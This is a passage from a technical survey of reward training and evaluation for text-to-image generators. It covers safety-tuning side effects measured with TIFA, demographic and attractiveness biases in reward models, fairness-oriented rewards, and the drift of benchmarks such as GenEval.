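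The controller was trained on 1,400 unsafe prompts from I2P and 1,400 ordinary captions. It lowered the unsafe rate of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.41 to 0.21 on new I2P prompts, and from 0.49 to 0.17 on adversarial versions of them. SAFREE, an existing method that needs no training, reached 0.21 on the plain prompts and 0.20 on the adversarial ones, so the controller adds fairly little in this test. It did keep image quality closer to the original model's, with a Fréchet inception distance of 15.76, compared with 17.12 for SAFREE and 14.43 for the original.

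Han and Lee used the same detectors for the reward and the test, so they repeated the evaluation with Q16, which they had not used in training. The unsafe rate on the plain prompts fell from 0.43 to 0.20, so the controller was not merely exploiting flaws in the detectors it was trained with. It still misses unsafe content that those detectors miss, and a single strength along a single direction may not suit a prompt that combines several kinds of unsafe content.

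More frequent control reduces unsafe images but slows generation. Acting at every step lowered the unsafe rate further, to 0.17, but raised the time per image from about 2 to 4.4 seconds. Acting every sixth step instead of every fifth raised the unsafe rate to 0.34.

### Damage that the usual metrics missed

Most of these studies check for side effects with the Fréchet inception distance and CLIP similarity on ordinary captions. The Fréchet distance doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt, and CLIP is weak at counting and word order. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) instead tests safety-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with TIFA, a benchmark of 25,829 questions drawn from 4,081 ordinary prompts, such as how many dogs there are or what colour the vase is. A vision-language model answers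 the questions from the generated images, and the score is the percentage of correct answers.

In the table, DES and AdvUnlearn retrain the text encoder, RECE edits the generator's weights, and SLD steers the sampling. Yousaf and colleagues propose SAGE as a repair. The last column gives the percentage of prompts that led to detected nudity, averaged over five sets of unsafe or adversarial prompts.

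| Method | TIFA | TIFA, food questions | CLIP similarity (× 100) | Fréchet inception distance | Unsafe outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 76.3 | 84.1 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6 |
| SLD | 73.9 | 82.3 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8 |
| RECE | 74.8 | 80.2 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1 |
| DES | 71.6 | 71.1 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 68.7 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4 |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 83.5 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2 |

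DES had side effects that barely showed on the older measures. Its Fréchet inception distance was better than the base model's, and its CLIP similarity was only one point lower. But its TIFA score fell from 76.3 to 71.6, and its score on questions about food, which is unrelated to nudity, fell by 13 points. The TIFA score of AdvUnlearn, the safest method in the table, fell to 63.1. The average GenEval score over the four skills in the comparison also fell, from 60.8 for the base model to 56.7 for DES and 54.2 for AdvUnlearn.

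Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text encoder. They convert $B$ ordinary prompts into vectors $z_i$ of length 1, with mean $\bar z$, and measure their spread:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2 .$$

The spread shrank to 0.80 of the base encoder's value under DES and to about 0.72 under AdvUnlearn. Prompts had moved closer together, which makes it harder for the generator to tell them apart. The team also compared each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after safety tuning. The categories of prompt whose neighbours changed most under DES also lost the most on TIFA (a correlation of −0.90 between neighbour overlap and TIFA loss). Food had the smallest spread ratio, 0.68.

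DES already has a loss term that keeps each ordinary prompt's vector near its original position. But it treats every prompt separately, so many small shifts can still add up to a different arrangement. SAGE adds two terms to DES. The first is

$$L_{\text{spread}} = \max(0,\,S_{\text{base}}-S) ,$$

which penalises the encoder only if the spread falls below the base encoder's. The second looks at each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours and computes one minus the correlation between their similarities in the old and the new encoder. It is lowest when prompts that used to be close are still close in the same order.

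Preserving the old arrangement can also restore old associations with nudity. The second term therefore adds the vector for the word "nudity" to the new encoder's vectors before comparing them. In a smaller test, leaving out this addition raised the rate of unsafe outputs from 1.1% to 4.3%.

With both terms, the TIFA score recovered to 75.4, and 1.2% of outputs were unsafe, compared with 67.6% for the base model. The spread term alone raised the score to 74.5. This result supports the diagnosis better than the correlations do, because the team changed the spread and the score rose. On a small set of long prompts, averaging 66 words, some loss remained, with the base model scoring 56.1, SAGE 53.0 and DES 44.5.

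The repair applies only to methods that retrain the text encoder, and it worked less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1. There the TIFA score fell from 79.1 to 75.7, and 12.2% of unsafe prompts still succeeded. Yousaf and colleagues also tested AlignGuard on this model. Its TIFA score was similar, at 75.9, but 36.5% of the prompts succeeded. The comparison somewhat favours SAGE, which has to suppress only nudity, while AlignGuard covers seven categories. AlignGuard's developers had measured an unsafe rate of only 12% on their own test prompts, which shows how strongly a safety figure depends on the prompts used.

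A developer should run a question-based test such as TIFA on ordinary prompts before and after safety training, and compare the scores for each category. The average score may barely change even if the generator gets much worse at a subject that nobody expected the training to affect.

### What the weights can't settle

Adversarial prompts can bring back some of the behaviour that safety training suppressed, and so can further fine-tuning once the weights are public. People who run an open model on their own computers can also remove a controller or filter. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has more control and usually adds several checks around the generator.

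OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes checks at three points. Text classifiers block requests before generation starts, image classifiers block pictures that users upload, and a final check screens the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the later model's safety measures as built on the same foundations, with additions for new risks. OpenAI can tighten or relax any of these checks without retraining the generator.

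Filters can block far more harmless requests than unsafe ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe, and a filter blocks 95% of unsafe requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 unsafe ones and 999 harmless ones. Training the generator reduces the number of unsafe images that reach the final filter. But if training and the filter rely on the same detector, the unsafe images that remain after training are mostly those the detector fails to recognise, so it is better to train with one detector and filter with another.

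Some decisions can't be built into a reward for images. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X. X first limited the feature on its platform to paying subscribers, then announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures there to show real people in revealing clothing.

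Many policies would allow a picture of an adult in a bikini. The harm in the Grok case depended on who was in the photograph, whether that person had agreed, and where the result appeared. None of this is visible in the finished image, so a score based on the image alone, such as NudeNet's or Q16's, would be the same for a swimwear advertisement and an edited photograph of a stranger. Only the operator of the service can consider the uploaded photograph and where the result will appear, and decide which edits to offer and to whom.

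## Checking how rewards change the way people are depicted

In the Grok case, users asked for the harmful pictures. A reward can also change how people look without anyone asking, because most prompts leave many details unspecified. "A photo of a doctor", for example, doesn't specify the doctor's sex, age, skin colour or looks. If a reward even slightly favours one group of people, training with a weak KL penalty can make that group dominate the pictures.

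### People who changed during optimisation

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested common rewards for such preferences using ReNO, which optimises an image's starting noise without changing the generator's weights. This let them compare each image before and after optimisation. They used three fast generators and optimised for one reward at a time, with 100 updates per image.

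The prompts in their first experiment named a sex, and many also gave a race and an everyday activity such as eating a pizza. None asked for even mildly sexual content. A classifier sorted the images into four grades of sexual content, and the team counted every grade above neutral as sexualised, including mild cases. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of sexualised images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The amount of exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

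The second experiment used prompts that named only an occupation and a setting. The team first searched for starting noises that made the generator draw, for example, a Black woman when the prompt said only "doctor". They then optimised the noise for each reward and classified the person again. With ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the images of Black people were then classified as White. Across all non-White groups, the share was 76.1% for ImageReward, 89.2% for HPS and 36.2% for CLIP similarity, while images of White people were almost always still classified as White. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the images of women were also reclassified as images of men.

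The search had steered the noise toward people the generator rarely draws for such prompts, so almost any change might have returned the image to the generator's default. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because in a control where the team minimised the rewards instead, images of non-White people tended to keep their classification.

Two other limits matter more to a developer. The experiments changed only the noise, so they show which way a reward pushes an image but not how far a training run would push it. The labels also reflect how CLIP represents a face. The team averaged the CLIP vectors of real portraits, grouped by self-reported race and sex, and gave each generated face the label of the nearest average. CLIP had also guided the search for starting noises, so its errors could affect both the search and the labels.

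Abdel Magid and colleagues then scored sets of faces that differ mainly in race or sex. HPS and ImageReward ranked White faces highest on average and Asian faces lowest, even for unflattering prompts with words such as "dishonest". When the prompt named an occupation, rewards tended to be higher for faces of the sex that holds most of those jobs in US labour statistics.

### The pull of attractive faces

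Some of these preferences may come from the people whose choices trained the rewards. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four. The participants believed AI had generated all the faces, but half were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the faces by image fidelity or quality, and others by aesthetic preference. The participants then rated how attractive each face was.

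The most informative comparison is between the two real photographs in a set, since neither contains generation errors. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether the instructions mentioned fidelity ($p = 0.0018$) or aesthetics ($p = 0.0006$). The effect was stronger with the aesthetic wording ($p = 0.028$). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced these ratings.

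Mannering and colleagues used these choices to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings. They matched the less attractive photographs against the more attractive generated faces, and the generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. In the reverse match, the more attractive photographs led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also smaller, at 10 points on a 100-point scale instead of 34. The team chose both match-ups to bring out the effect, so the simulation shows that a leaderboard can rank attractive faces above real ones, but it doesn't measure the error in any existing leaderboard.

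The reward models have the same tendency. The team took 100 face images and used an editing network to vary 40 attributes, such as age, make-up and attractiveness, one at a time, which gave 16,000 images. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score for four of the five human preference models: 0.68 for HPS v2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. ImageReward's correlation was only 0.30, perhaps because its annotators' instructions put less weight on personal taste. Editing attractiveness can change other things, including image quality, but HPSv3 scores also correlated with attractiveness on unedited photographs, at 0.35 in each of two datasets.

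Mannering and colleagues also trained the generators' weights, which the noise experiments had left unchanged. They used AlignProp to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2.1, and DRaFT to train a small face generator on PickScore. In both cases, the faces became younger and more often female after training, and a separate network rated them as more attractive. Non-White faces from the small generator also often became White. Training removed some visible defects too, so some of the changes were improvements.

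Optimising for the reward could override the prompt. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α produced images with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of noise optimisation on the reward model HPS v2.1, the average was 0.87, and the HPS score had improved from 0.284 to 0.348.

Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only if the prompt mentions it. For other prompts, they replace the score $S$ with

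$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1 ,$$

where $A$ is the predicted attractiveness. They choose the two constants so that $\hat S$ stays close to $S$ but reveals as little as possible about $A$. For HPSv3 on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this lowered the correlation with attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction is cheap, but it inherits the errors of the network that predicts attractiveness, and the test covered only the scores, not a generator trained on them.

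### From preference data to video

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced the preference for men or women from human choices to reward models to a trained video generator. Video models often learn from rewards built for still images, so the evidence is also relevant to image generators.

The researchers began with pairs of images, one of a man and one of a woman doing the same activity. In HPD v2, annotators preferred the man for 18 of the 26 activities with enough pairs, while Pick-a-Pic users preferred the woman for 11 of 18. The researchers then measured how differently each reward model scored men and women in generated images, and trained a video model on three of the rewards. The prompts in the gender test named an activity and an ethnic group but no sex.

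| Reward in training | Reward's score for men minus that for women | Men among the people in the videos | Chance that two videos show different ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 90% | 14% |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 13% |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 10% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 15% |

The second column is in standard deviations of the score. The percentages of men follow from the published gender score, which is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. The last column comes from prompts that named no ethnic group either.

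Each reward changes depictions in the direction of its preference, but a slight preference can produce a large change. HPS v2.1 and PickScore favour women only slightly, yet both made the video model depict women much more often. Developers also have to measure each attribute separately, because HPS v2.1 brought the sexes closer to balance while ethnic variety fell.

Cai and colleagues also shifted the gender balance on purpose. They trained a reward model on pairs in which the woman was always preferred, and the share of men in the videos fell from 90% to 65%. With the labels reversed, it rose to 98%. They didn't train a neutral reward because they expected it to leave the base model's imbalance in place. A reward biased in the opposite direction can correct the imbalance, but the developer has to stop training near the intended balance, because the reward doesn't indicate when that point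 is reached.

### A filter built on a few people's taste

Rewards also affect who appears in the training data. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined LAION's aesthetics predictor, which helped select training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. They took 1.2 billion images with English captions and compared those scoring at least 6.5, a common cutoff for high quality, with the rest. Captions that mentioned women were more common above the cutoff than expected by chance, and captions that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. The word "woman" or "women" occurred in 15,706 captions above the cutoff, "gay" in 102 and "lesbian" in 20. Because the audit counted words, it can miss traits that captions rarely mention, such as a person being white.

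The scores given to artworks similarly indicate whose taste they reflect. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 reached the cutoff of 6.5, and none came from the museum's Islamic or Egyptian departments or from the one that covers Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic scenes of Paris, 208 reached the cutoff, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso.

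Taylor and colleagues traced these results to how the predictor was made. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures, for which the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining images. LAION's founder weighted the three sources according to what looked best to him. Given this history, a bias toward Western and photographic images is unsurprising, although the history isn't proof of which dataset caused which bias.

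### Does the pixel-level audit contradict this?

In August 2026, a different kind of audit seemed to contradict earlier findings. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) took 210 photographs of real faces and made only the skin lighter or darker, in steps of up to 15 points on a 100-point lightness scale. A scorer that prefers light skin should give the lightened versions higher scores. The LAION predictor and PickScore instead scored the original photographs near the top and gave lower scores to versions changed in either direction.

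To check whether the penalty had anything to do with skin, Xu applied the same change to everything except the skin. The penalty was about as large, at 0.81 times the original for the LAION predictor and 1.22 times for PickScore, and neither ratio differed reliably from 1. Xu concludes that these two scorers respond mainly to departures from the original image. However, this doesn't explain why PickScore rewarded strong blurring. It also doesn't apply to ImageReward or HPS v2, which showed no consistent penalty for altered photographs.

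Xu ran the same test on generated faces and got a misleading result. The LAION predictor seemed to give darker skin higher scores, and picking the best of four versions shifted the skin tone by 26 degrees on a scale dermatologists use, or about one level on another common six-level scale. On real photographs the shift was 0.2 degrees, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The two audits don't conflict, because they measure different things. Suppose a scorer gives a photograph of person $i$, with the skin changed by $\delta$, the score

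$$s_i(\delta) = g_i + q_i - h(\delta) ,$$

where $g_i$ is a bonus for the group the person appears to belong to, $q_i$ reflects everything else about the photograph, and $h$ is the penalty for altering it. Xu subtracts the score of the unaltered photograph, which leaves $s_i(\delta) - s_i(0) = -h(\delta)$ when $h(0)=0$. The group bonus cancels, however large it is. Abdel Magid and colleagues compare different faces, so their method can detect $g_i$, but it can also pick up unintended differences in $q_i$. People also judge race by features such as hair and face shape, which Xu left unchanged, and Xu states that the results neither confirm nor refute the earlier ones. Abdel Magid and colleagues found the strongest shift toward White faces with HPS and ImageReward, the two scorers to which Xu's explanation doesn't apply.

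Xu's result weakens one part of the earlier evidence. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched faces made by image generators, and these sometimes differed in earrings, facial hair or background, so some of the gap between groups may come from how the faces were rendered. This matters less for their optimisation experiment, because a user who asks for a better picture of a Black doctor and gets a White one has a problem whether the reward responded to race or to something the generator draws differently for each race. It also matters less for the evidence on attractiveness, which includes real photographs.

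### Training toward a chosen mix

Removing a reward's preferences would still leave the base model's imbalance. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes earlier findings that image generators show too few darker-skinned people in admired or high-status roles. It also warns that new models may learn from such images and reinforce the imbalance. To correct it, a developer has to score a set of images together. *PopAlign* (2024) points out that variety in general isn't enough, since a set of white male doctors with different hairstyles and backgrounds is also varied.

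*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) describes an early method that starts from a target distribution, such as half women and half men. The generator makes a batch of images, and a classifier estimates each face's category. The method then finds the smallest set of changes that would make the batch match the target. If eight of ten faces look male, it assigns the target "female" to the three that look least clearly male and leaves the other faces' categories unchanged. Training moves each face toward its assigned category, while a second loss keeps the rest of the image close to the original.

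Fair-GRPO, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, introduced, adapts the group comparison of Flow-GRPO. For a group of $N$ images, of which $N_k$ fall into category $k$, an image in that category earns

$$r_k = \log\frac{N-N_k}{N_k} .$$

In a group of 24 images, 18 of men and 6 of women, each image of a man gets a reward of $\log(6/18) \approx -1.10$ and each image of a woman gets $+1.10$. With 12 of each, all rewards are zero. With three or more categories, the method subtracts the average over the categories so that a balanced group again gets zero. If a category is missing from the group, there is no image of it to reward, so a category that the base model almost never draws may stay rare.

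Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, use soft scores, so an image can earn credit without clearly belonging to a category. For each of $D$ categories, they take the best score $r_d$ in a set of $k$ images and add up these maxima:

$$G = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \max_{i\le k}\, r_d(x_i) .$$

An image earns credit for a category only by raising that category's best score, so different images gain by showing different people. If every image belongs to exactly one category, and category $d$ has probability $q_d$, the expected total is

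$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\big[1-(1-q_d)^k\big] ,$$

which is the expected number of categories that appear in the set. With two categories and $k=2$, a 90:10 split gives $0.99 + 0.19 = 1.18$, and an even split gives $0.75 + 0.75 = 1.50$. For any $k$ above 1 the even split is the only maximum. With $k=1$ the total is always 1, so scoring images separately can't produce balance.

They trained on 1,080 prompts about people whose appearance the prompt left open, using five perceived-race categories and two perceived-gender categories. To measure the result, they used a fairness score,

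$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_d |p_d - 1/D|}{2(1-1/D)} ,$$

where $p_d$ is the share of category $d$ in the output. It equals 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone belongs to one category. An 80:20 split between two categories gives 0.4. Training raised the score by 0.22 to 0.36 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 on FLUX.1-dev, with image quality and fidelity to the prompt maintained. Three automatic classifiers agreed on the improvement, and two of them had played no part in training.

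The fairness score pools the images from all prompts, so a model that drew every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman could score 1 for gender if the test contained equal numbers of doctors and nurses. Chen and colleagues avoid this by also measuring balance separately for prompts such as "a professional person" and "an aggressive person", and reporting a result near the worst of these. Developers should also check prompts individually.

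### Who chooses the target

All these methods need a target, and the formulas don't justify any particular one. For pilots, the target could be half women, the share of women among working pilots, or their share in the user's own country. Cai and colleagues compare their results with an even split but describe it as a way of exposing imbalance, not as a claim about how the world is or should be. The list of categories is also a choice. If it has two genders and five races, training doesn't encourage the generator to show people outside those categories, and Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that their race categories are incomplete.

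A general target for how people are depicted can give wrong results on some prompts. In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini for historical pictures received images that included Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms of the Second World War. Google paused Gemini's generation of people and later restored it with a newer model. The company explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. Variety is a sensible default for "a doctor", but "a German soldier in 1943" greatly narrows who should be in the picture, even though it names no race.

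Reward training could repeat this mistake even if no rule mentions history. A model that learns to vary the people in "a photo of a person" may also vary them when a prompt calls for someone specific. The training set should include prompts with a fixed answer, such as historical scenes and named roles in a particular place, with a reward for getting them right.

The case for common standards rests on effects that no single user sees. Someone who asks for one picture of a chief executive has no reason to complain about the result, but a million such pictures can still leave out most kinds of people. The people left out may not be users, in which case their preferences never enter the data. Mannering and colleagues add that exposure to idealised faces is linked to body dissatisfaction. But someone has to set a common standard, and the LAION predictor shows how easily the taste of a few volunteers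 can be mistaken for general quality.

Taylor and colleagues therefore want developers to give up universal measures of beauty and describe different tastes instead. Rewards fitted to individual users would suit a painter who likes abstract work. They are less convincing for how people look, because a reward trained on someone's clicks would also learn the preference for attractive faces that the 47 participants showed even when judging fidelity. It would be better to let users state their preferences openly. *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing* (2026) does this by letting the user specify a target distribution. It also describes an earlier tool, DiffusionWorldViewer, which shows users the demographic mix a model produces and lets them change it.

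Explicit prompts should take priority, within safety limits. If a user asks for a Black female doctor or an unattractive face, a reward that steers the generator toward something else makes the product worse by any of these views. When the prompt doesn't specify how a person should look, a reasonable order is to follow what the time and place in the prompt imply, then any setting the user has chosen, and then the developer's default. The developer should publish that default so that people can object to it.

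### Running the check

A developer can test for these effects with the checkpoints from an ordinary training run:

1. Write prompts that leave a person's appearance open, covering several occupations and activities. Generate at least 400 images per prompt from the base model and from the trained model, with the same noise seeds. With 400 images, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.
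2. Label perceived sex, age and skin tone or race with two classifiers, at least one of which shares no network with the reward, and have people check a sample. Compare the shares prompt by prompt.
3. Run a sexual-content classifier on harmless prompts about women and men, and compare the increase for each.
4. Add prompts that specify an appearance, including unflattering ones, and historical prompts with a known answer. Count how often the trained model gets them wrong when the base model got them right.
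5. If a share has moved, score the base model's images for that prompt with each reward separately. If one reward scores the growing group higher, correct or replace it before training again. If none does, look for a feature that the group's images share, such as studio lighting, since the reward may favour that instead.

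## Measuring whether the trained model is better

A higher score on a benchmark that shares its prompts, scoring network or judge with the training run is weak evidence that the images improved. An evaluation therefore starts by listing everything used in training.

### Separating the test from the training

A test can overstate a model's improvement if its prompts come from the same templates as the training prompts, even when no exact prompt appears in both sets. A model trained on thousands of sentences like "a photo of a dog left of a bench" may handle new ones well and still gain little on prompts people write themselves. Mun and colleagues saw such a gap with EPIC, their method for checking and editing images after generation. Its large gain on GenEval2 came on template prompts. On 600 natural-language prompts, the score rose only from 81.1% to 83.3%, which was not statistically significant.

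The reward model can't serve as evidence of improvement, and a second preference model that learned from the same human choices is little better.

GenEval2 normally uses a Qwen vision-language model as its judge, so a developer who trained on a Qwen-based reward should repeat the test with a judge from another model family. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li and colleagues scored images with a Qwen model and again with InternVL3.5-38B. If a gain appears only under the judge related to the reward, the generator has probably learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses.

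### What each kind of score can detect

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-classification network called Inception-V3 turns every image into a list of features. The metric then summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its features and computes

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big) ,$$

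where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. With a single feature, this is $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$. Suppose the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A generator with mean 0.5 and the right spread gets 0.25, and so does one with the right mean and half the spread. FID therefore responds both to a change of style and to a loss of variety, but the number doesn't reveal which one occurred.

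FID is calculated without the prompts, so it would stay the same even if the images were shuffled and every prompt got the wrong picture. It also penalises any difference from the reference photographs, including differences that people like. Small samples inflate FID, so a fair comparison between two models requires the same number of images from each.

CLIPScore measures the CLIP similarity between an image and its prompt. Ghosh and colleagues used the best cutoff for each task to classify images as right or wrong by CLIPScore, then compared the results with human labels. They matched on 80% of images, compared with 83% for GenEval's detector. CLIPScore was slightly better than the detector for single objects and colours but 22 percentage points worse for counting.

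A detector-based score such as GenEval's gives the reason for each failure, but only for the object types and properties that its rules cover. *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026) shows that such scores often fail on artistic styles rare in the detector's training data. It also gives examples, for both detector-based and question-based methods, of distorted images with high scores and better-looking images with low ones.

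Question-based scoring goes back to *TIFA* (2023), in which a language model writes questions about the prompt and another model answers them from the image. Scores fell rapidly for prompts with more than five objects, people, animals or foods. Scores for real photographs stayed steady, so the fall came from the generators rather than the answering model. Running a metric on real photographs is an easy way to check the metric.

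The questions can miss part of the prompt. For EPIC, a vision-language model lists each prompt's requirements, a task much like writing the questions. An audit found these lists complete for 98% of GenEval2's template prompts but only 74% of the prompts in DrawBench, a set of 200 more varied requests. Even complete questions usually cover only what the prompt mentions, so an extra limb or a smeared background doesn't lower the score. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) also warn in *WeGenBench* that vision-language models frequently accept incorrect lettering in images, so they add text-recognition software and report fidelity, aesthetics and text rendering separately.

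### How GenEval aged

GenEval has been the standard test of fidelity since 2023, and many reward-training results depend on it. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) checked it against 23,226 human annotations of images from eight generators, with three annotators per image. The table compares the two scores on the original prompts.

| Generator | GenEval's checker (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
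| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The checker's scores were within about 3 points of human judgement for the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. It ranked Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people rated Gemini highest. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark, far less than the checker's error on Gemini.

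The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs that usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew a table like this and passed. Bagel failed because the detector mistook its table for a bench. Kamath and colleagues call it benchmark drift when the generated images change but the detector stays the same.

GenEval also has little room left to measure improvement. When the four newest generators received longer, rewritten versions of the prompts, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of each one's images.

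Many developers now use the checker itself for reward training, which adds another problem. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score to 95%, while Gemini, on rewritten prompts, scored 82.1% with the checker and 96.7% with human raters. The smaller model's 13-point lead can't mean that it follows prompts better than Gemini. Part of its gain is real, since human raters confirmed a large improvement on position prompts, but part probably comes from drawing objects in ways the detector recognizes more easily. Conversely, a model trained without GenEval, such as the one in *UniEvo-VL* (2026), may score below 95% without being worse at following prompts.

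A 2026 audit suggests that most of GenEval's failures on EPIC images were false. Mun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the 227 EPIC images that GenEval had failed, and it accepted 190 of them, or 84%. It accepted all 19 failures on prompts for one or two objects, 32 of 36 on position, and 29 of 41 on colours. The audit left out the images that had passed, so the 84% is not the rate at which GenEval rejects good images. If GPT-5.5's verdicts and GenEval's passes were all correct, only 37 of the 2,212 images, under 2%, were wrong. However, GPT-5.5 can also be too lenient, and no people checked its verdicts.

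### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues built a successor with 800 prompts. Each prompt combines 3 to 10 elements, which can be objects, attributes, counts or relations such as "behind" or "chasing". Half of the 40 objects are not in COCO, and counts go up to seven.

In a human evaluation, the best model, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the elements right, but it got every element right in only 35.8% of prompts. If each element independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, a prompt with six elements would succeed 39% of the time and one with ten elements 20%. The measured success rate fell close to zero for the longest prompts. Models drew objects and attributes well but struggled with counts, positions and verbs.

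The automatic score, Soft-TIFA, uses one question per element and records the probability $p_k$ that the judge gives to the right answer. For $K$ elements there are two ways to average:

$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k , \qquad \text{GM} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k\Big) .$$

Suppose four elements score 0.99 and the fifth scores 0.05. The arithmetic mean is 0.80 and the geometric mean is 0.54, but a person would mark the image wrong. The geometric mean falls further when one element fails, but it is not the share of correct images. For Gemini, the geometric mean was 44.6%, although people accepted only 31.0% of the images. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) adds that the geometric mean isn't the share of satisfied requirements either.

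On the benchmark it was designed for, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA ranked a correct image above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. *SANEval* (2026), a competing benchmark, compared scores with human ratings of images from six proprietary generators and found much weaker agreement, with correlations of −0.03 for GenEval and 0.22 for its own score. One likely reason is that strong generators make few gross errors, so the differences left to predict are mostly subtle.

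Replacing the detector with a vision-language model doesn't stop the evaluation from becoming outdated. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three Qwen models released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each agreed well with people on generators older than itself, but less and less on newer ones. Soft-TIFA lost less agreement, but they expect it may drift too. They recommend judges with open weights, since a company can change or withdraw a closed model and make old scores impossible to reproduce.

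### Harder tests in late 2026

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) collects 801 prompts that current models mostly fail, such as requests for 23 dice that add up to 131 or a boat's compass whose needle points at the setting sun. A strict score counts an image only if it meets every hard requirement. GPT-4.1 also rates aesthetics from 0 to 10.

| Model | Strict score (%) | Aesthetic rating |
|---|---|---|
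| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5 | 4.61 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 5.08 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 4.62 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 5.51 |
| Nano Banana | 5.5 | 2.99 |

Nano Banana is another name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the model that nearly solved GenEval when people scored its images. The leader, GPT-6 Astra, is a language model rather than an image generator. It draws the picture by writing a program, which makes it easy to get exact numbers right but harder to make the picture attractive. When another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%. Much of the difficulty is therefore in working out what to draw, although rewriting didn't help with three-dimensional layout.

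Asking a vision-language model directly for the number of dice is unreliable. Hu and colleagues have it mark every die with a box and check each box, and a short program then counts the boxes and adds up the dots. On 117 questions of this kind, agreement with people rose from 68.4% to 91.5%. If the marking fails, the score excludes that task. This happens more often with weaker models, so their scores cover fewer tasks and are only roughly comparable with those of stronger models.

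Scores on other tests are rising quickly toward the maximum. Hu and colleagues cite scores of 74.6% for GPT-Image-2 on GenExam, which draws on school and university subjects, and 53.7% for Nano Banana Pro on MathGen, which covers mathematical figures.

An easier test is more useful to some developers than the hardest one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 1.0% on *GenOlympiad*, so even a substantial improvement might not show in its score. The same model starts at about 18% on GenEval2, where its score has room to rise or fall.

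### Asking people

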